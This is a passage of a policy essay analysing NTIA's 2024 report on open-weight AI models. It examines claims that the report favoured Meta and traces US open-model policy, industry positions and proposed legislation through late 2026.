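NTIA conceded much of this. It noted that most research examines models already released, and that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". It thought this could continue unless research and monitoring improved. The government would thus need to show that the risks substantially outweighed the benefits before restricting a model, while a developer could publish one without showing the opposite.

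NTIA's definition of marginal risk makes the problem worse. When officials consider restricting a future model, they are supposed to ask how much risk it would add beyond the risk from open models already in circulation. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could add up to a large danger even though no single one added much. NTIA did say that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one, but it proposed no limit on the total risk.

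NTIA responded to the case for acting early by arguing that banning the release of even some weights would make it harder for researchers, regulators, civil society and companies to gather evidence about the technology. It considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing, though not sufficient for the most thorough kind. Outsiders who can only send questions to a company's service cannot look inside the model, and the company can withdraw their access.

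This is a good reply to calls for a general ban in 2024, when even MIRI thought that year's models probably could not cause a catastrophe. It is weaker against a temporary delay for the most capable models, such as the period of controlled access that Google had suggested. During the delay, a developer could give the weights to vetted researchers and watch how customers used the model. NTIA's own plan to audit closed models depends on the government being able to learn a good deal about a model before anyone publishes its weights. NTIA mentioned staged release as one form of restriction, but did not separately consider whether a delay would produce more evidence than it prevented.

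NTIA was closer to Meta than to Google on the default for future models. But Meta's camp was not alone in wanting to wait. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which called the risks of biological weapons "grave", told NTIA that it was not yet asking for export controls on these models. It wanted the government to prepare the controls in case the danger arrived.

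## Who called the report a win for Meta, and what happened afterwards, July 2024 to December 2026

NTIA described its report in two ways on the day of publication. Its press release, headed "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", said the agency's advice meant "embracing openness" (NTIA, 2024). The heading of its fact sheet instead emphasised "Monitoring, But Not Mandating Restrictions" (NTIA, 2024). The texts below the headings differed less. Both mentioned possible future restrictions, and the fact sheet began by supporting wide access to the "key components of powerful AI models". But a journalist who read only the headings could have taken the report as either an endorsement or a cautious delay. Endorsement was the less accurate reading, because NTIA had considered and rejected a policy of promoting openness. The agency is therefore partly responsible for coverage that left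 out its conditions.

### What the press claimed

Axios listed Meta, IBM and start-ups as winners from the advice, but did not suggest that officials had wanted to help any of them. It reasoned that government support for open models was "good news" for companies competing with those that had dominated the market from the start. It gave hardly any reason for calling OpenAI and Google losers. Neither had asked NTIA for a ban, so any loss was probably indirect, because free rivals to their paid services would stay legal. Axios also wrote that the administration was "instructing the government" not to restrict open models, but NTIA could only advise.

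The Associated Press went further and attributed support for open source to the White House itself (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*, republished by PBS). That is only half of the strong claim, because an administration can favour open models without favouring Meta. O'Brien used Meta and OpenAI to describe the debate but did not write that the White House had chosen between them. He also noted that JD Vance, Donald Trump's running mate, had strongly supported open-source AI. Support in both parties gave officials a political reason, unrelated to Meta, to leave open models unrestricted.

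The quotation that best supports the strong claim comes from O'Brien's interview with Davidson. Davidson said that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk", and that the report took "a more balanced view". He evidently thought that fears of very powerful AI had dominated the debate in 2023 and that NTIA had corrected for this. Safety groups could fairly read the remark as a rebuff. But Davidson added that officials still had concerns about safety, and he did not mention Meta.

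Lobbying may have contributed to the change of mood. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico article published before the report, described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz among the participants. It credited the campaign with getting key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Representative Ted Lieu, who in 2023 had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. NTIA made a similar demand for evidence. But the article was about Congress, and researchers at Stanford and Princeton had made the same argument directly to NTIA.

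ITPro's *Open source AI just got a major seal of approval* relied on the Associated Press story and attributed the approval to "US regulators", although NTIA is not a regulator. It also quoted people who were less impressed, including Amanda Brock, the head of the open-technology group OpenUK. She complained that Meta and the press insisted on calling such systems "open source", and said that the licence for Meta's Llama models restricted commercial use. Someone could therefore welcome the report and still think that Meta did not deserve the credit for openness.

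In the first days, DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses ‘open’ AI models* (2024) came closest to claiming that the administration had sided with Meta. It set Meta against OpenAI and Google, and concluded that the government was "clearly sold on the idea" of open models. But that conclusion depended on its incorrect report that NTIA thought the benefits outweighed the risks, when NTIA had found the evidence inconclusive.

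Nextgov made a similar mistake, writing that NTIA had found that the weights of general-purpose models "should be publicly available". NTIA had advised the government not to stop developers from publishing weights, which is different from advising developers to publish them. Broadband Breakfast's *Biden-Harris Administration Wants to Keep AI Models Open* (2024) also presented advice against restrictions as a general preference for open models, and attributed that preference to the whole administration.

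Jules's blog post *America's Open AI Strategy* makes the strong claim outright: "The Department of Commerce just picked a side." The post is undated, but it refers to rules issued in 2025, so it cannot have been part of the original coverage. The byline describes Jules as an "AI Writer and Technology Analyst", and the post contains no reporting on what officials intended. Jules also calls government policy "a huge win for Mark Zuckerberg", but is referring to a later exemption from export controls. The post shows that the strong claim circulated but does little to support it.

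*Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, published in the newsletter From the New World, came closest to describing safety campaigners as the losers. It called the report great news for anyone worried about "a doomsday cult taking over the US government". But it did not mention Meta, and it noted that NTIA had taken "the middle choice" of three, dismissing both immediate restrictions and full support for open source. None of these 2024 articles stated that Biden had sided with Meta or named a safety group as a loser.

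Other writers led with the report's recommendation to monitor open models. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* called the report "ultimately inconclusive" about whether restrictions were needed. Shibu (2024), in *Revolutionary Tools*, discussed the report alongside Zuckerberg's essay of the previous week, but quoted a cybersecurity executive who thought NTIA had found "a prudent middle ground". In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Cody Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, praised NTIA for wanting to build the government's expertise before imposing bans. He said this was not "a free pass" for open models, and that Congress could still require audits, pass privacy laws and prohibit some harmful uses.

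### Davidson's answer about business interests

Axios asked Davidson how NTIA had separated the "huge business interests" on both sides from the security argument. Davidson replied that the agency had received comments from across the spectrum and held listening sessions with industry, civil society and other governments. He said NTIA had concluded from these that there was value in allowing openness while monitoring future risks.

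Davidson did not really answer the question. Hearing many people makes it harder for one company to dominate, but he did not explain how NTIA had discounted self-interested arguments. He was more specific about the decision itself, saying that the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely, so NTIA had chosen to "monitor, but not mandate". This matches the reasoning in the report. He also warned that requirements might eventually be necessary, which suggests he was not trying to reassure Meta.

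### How supporters of open models reacted

The AI Alliance, Meta and IBM's group, called the report "forward-thinking" and named Meta's Llama and IBM's Granite among the models that showed the value of open weights. It also approvingly quoted the full text of NTIA's call for monitoring. IBM's research director, Darío Gil, told Nextgov that the report should "accelerate investment in developing and adopting" open-source AI. Gil was expressing a hope about what the government would do next, since NTIA had not advised agencies to use open models.

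Groups without Meta's commercial interests were also pleased. New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024) praised the focus on marginal risk. According to MeriTalk, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said NTIA had "correctly concluded" that there was too little evidence of new risks to justify restrictions, and that everyone from developers to ordinary consumers benefited from openness. Mozilla wanted federal money to make open-source AI "a true counterweight to Big Tech". If these groups and Meta all won, the result is weak evidence of whom NTIA meant to help.

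On 2 August 2024, three days after NTIA published its report, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to the California senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to adopt safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The firm argued that the bill favoured closed models and that the shutdown duty applied even to copies outside the developer's control, which Wiener disputed. On the benefits of openness, the firm cited its own comment to NTIA rather than the new report. Its lawyers may have drafted the letter before the report came out.

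California's SB 1047 matters to the weak claim because it threatened Meta more immediately than anything NTIA had considered. The bill was already before the legislature, while a federal restriction would have needed further steps after NTIA's report. NTIA's advice could not bind California. Meta and OpenAI both opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### Andreessen's account and the January 2025 export rule

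Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had endorsed Trump two weeks before the report came out. Andreessen later said that Biden officials had told them in May 2024 that AI would be left to two or three large companies under close government control, with no room for start-ups. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, responded in a March 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. He said he had met Andreessen once, but did not describe the conversation in detail. He cited the administration's record, including the competition passages in Biden's executive order, as evidence that it had wanted many companies in the field.

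Without a record of the meeting, it is hard to know what the officials said. Andreessen had an interest in justifying his endorsement, and Buchanan in defending his old employer. But whichever of them is right, the meeting counts against the strong claim that the administration sided with Meta. If Andreessen is right, the White House favoured a few large companies shortly before NTIA reported, and NTIA's advice did not reflect that preference. If he misunderstood or exaggerated, a member of Meta's own board still left thinking the administration was against him. His partners took a similar view the following year. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) described a shift from "pause AI" to winning a race, and blamed earlier executive orders for chilling innovation.

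Biden's officials gave open models an advantage in January 2025, a week before they left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another Commerce Department agency, issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open weights. Jules called this exemption a win for Zuckerberg. On its face, the rule is better evidence for the strong claim than NTIA's report, because it imposed a requirement on closed laboratories that did not apply to Meta's open models.

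However, the exemption had a legal explanation. American export controls generally do not cover published technology, and anyone can download open weights. The rule also left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since controlling them would achieve little. Each advance by Meta could therefore have freed some of its rivals' models from control. In May 2025, before most of the requirements applied, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the rule had little practical effect.

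### Trump's open-model policy and the missing monitoring programme

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, directed agencies to encourage open-source and open-weight AI, partly because such models could become global standards. NTIA had declined to recommend promoting open models a year earlier. The plan asked the agency to bring companies and other groups together to help smaller businesses adopt them.

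Meta's allies also had unusual access under Trump. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* reported that top White House officials regularly called Andreessen Horowitz before any other outsider when considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. Its sources were current and former White House and congressional aides. Similar reporting about Meta and NTIA in 2024 would make the strong claim much more plausible.

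Davidson had hoped for more continuity. When Axios asked whether Biden's reporting requirements would survive a Trump presidency, he said NTIA's approach had bipartisan support and should be "sustainable over time". He also thought the government and researchers could set up the necessary evaluations "fairly quickly", with much of the data coming from the US AI Safety Institute.

Some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended took place. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it later evaluated open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the government does not appear to have built the more systematic programme of indicators and thresholds that NTIA had proposed. The lack of restrictions, which helped Meta,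 therefore continued after Biden left office, while the monitoring that was supposed to justify it was only partly carried out.

In summer 2026 the White House finalised a framework for voluntary review of AI models' cyber capabilities before release. It did not publish the framework, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the review covered only the most advanced closed models. Tech Brew asked whether this was a "win for the open-weight camp", and guessed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would be happier than Anthropic's, Dario Amodei.

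Tech Brew suggested that reviewing open models might be pointless because users can remove the safeguards. Officials therefore shouldn't rely on the safeguards, but they could still test what a model does without them. Reviewing only closed models could still provide the early warning NTIA wanted, if officials used the results that way.

### The companies change places

The two camps of 2024 had largely dissolved by July 2026. On 24 July many companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. Microsoft's copy lists Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz as signatories, along with Google and OpenAI, the two companies that Axios had called losers. Anthropic is not listed, although Amodei has said the company never sought a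 ban.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. By signing, Google changed its emphasis from 2024, when it told NTIA that some future models might need a presumption against open release. The two positions are compatible, since a restriction on a model with proven dangerous capabilities need not be premature. OpenAI had moved further by publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its signature suggests that its interests were never simply opposed to open weights, although it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted two years earlier.

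Meta had become less committed to openness. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had released both open and proprietary models over the previous year. Its most advanced model on the market, Muse Spark, was closed. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan saw other possible motives, including a wish to regain momentum after Meta's recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

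These changes reduce the benefit Meta got from NTIA under the weak claim. The freedom to publish weights is worth less to a company that keeps its best model private, and Meta chose to do that without any restriction from Washington. The freedom still had some value because Meta could return to publishing weights, which it did when its strategy changed.

Chinese developers had also taken the lead in open weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index on 3 December. Meta had warned NTIA in 2024 that other countries would fill the gap if the United States restricted open models. The United States imposed no such restriction, but other countries filled the gap anyway. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg concluded that Washington should do more to help. According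 to Nolan, he opposed limiting access to foreign open models and wanted the government to remove hurdles for American ones, including disadvantages in obtaining training data.

Congress may yet give the government the power that NTIA wanted to keep in reserve. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, the news site Transformer (2026) described three major proposals as of 4 December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A general power to block releases would cover open weights unless Congress exempted them, and it would matter most for them because nobody can undo their release.
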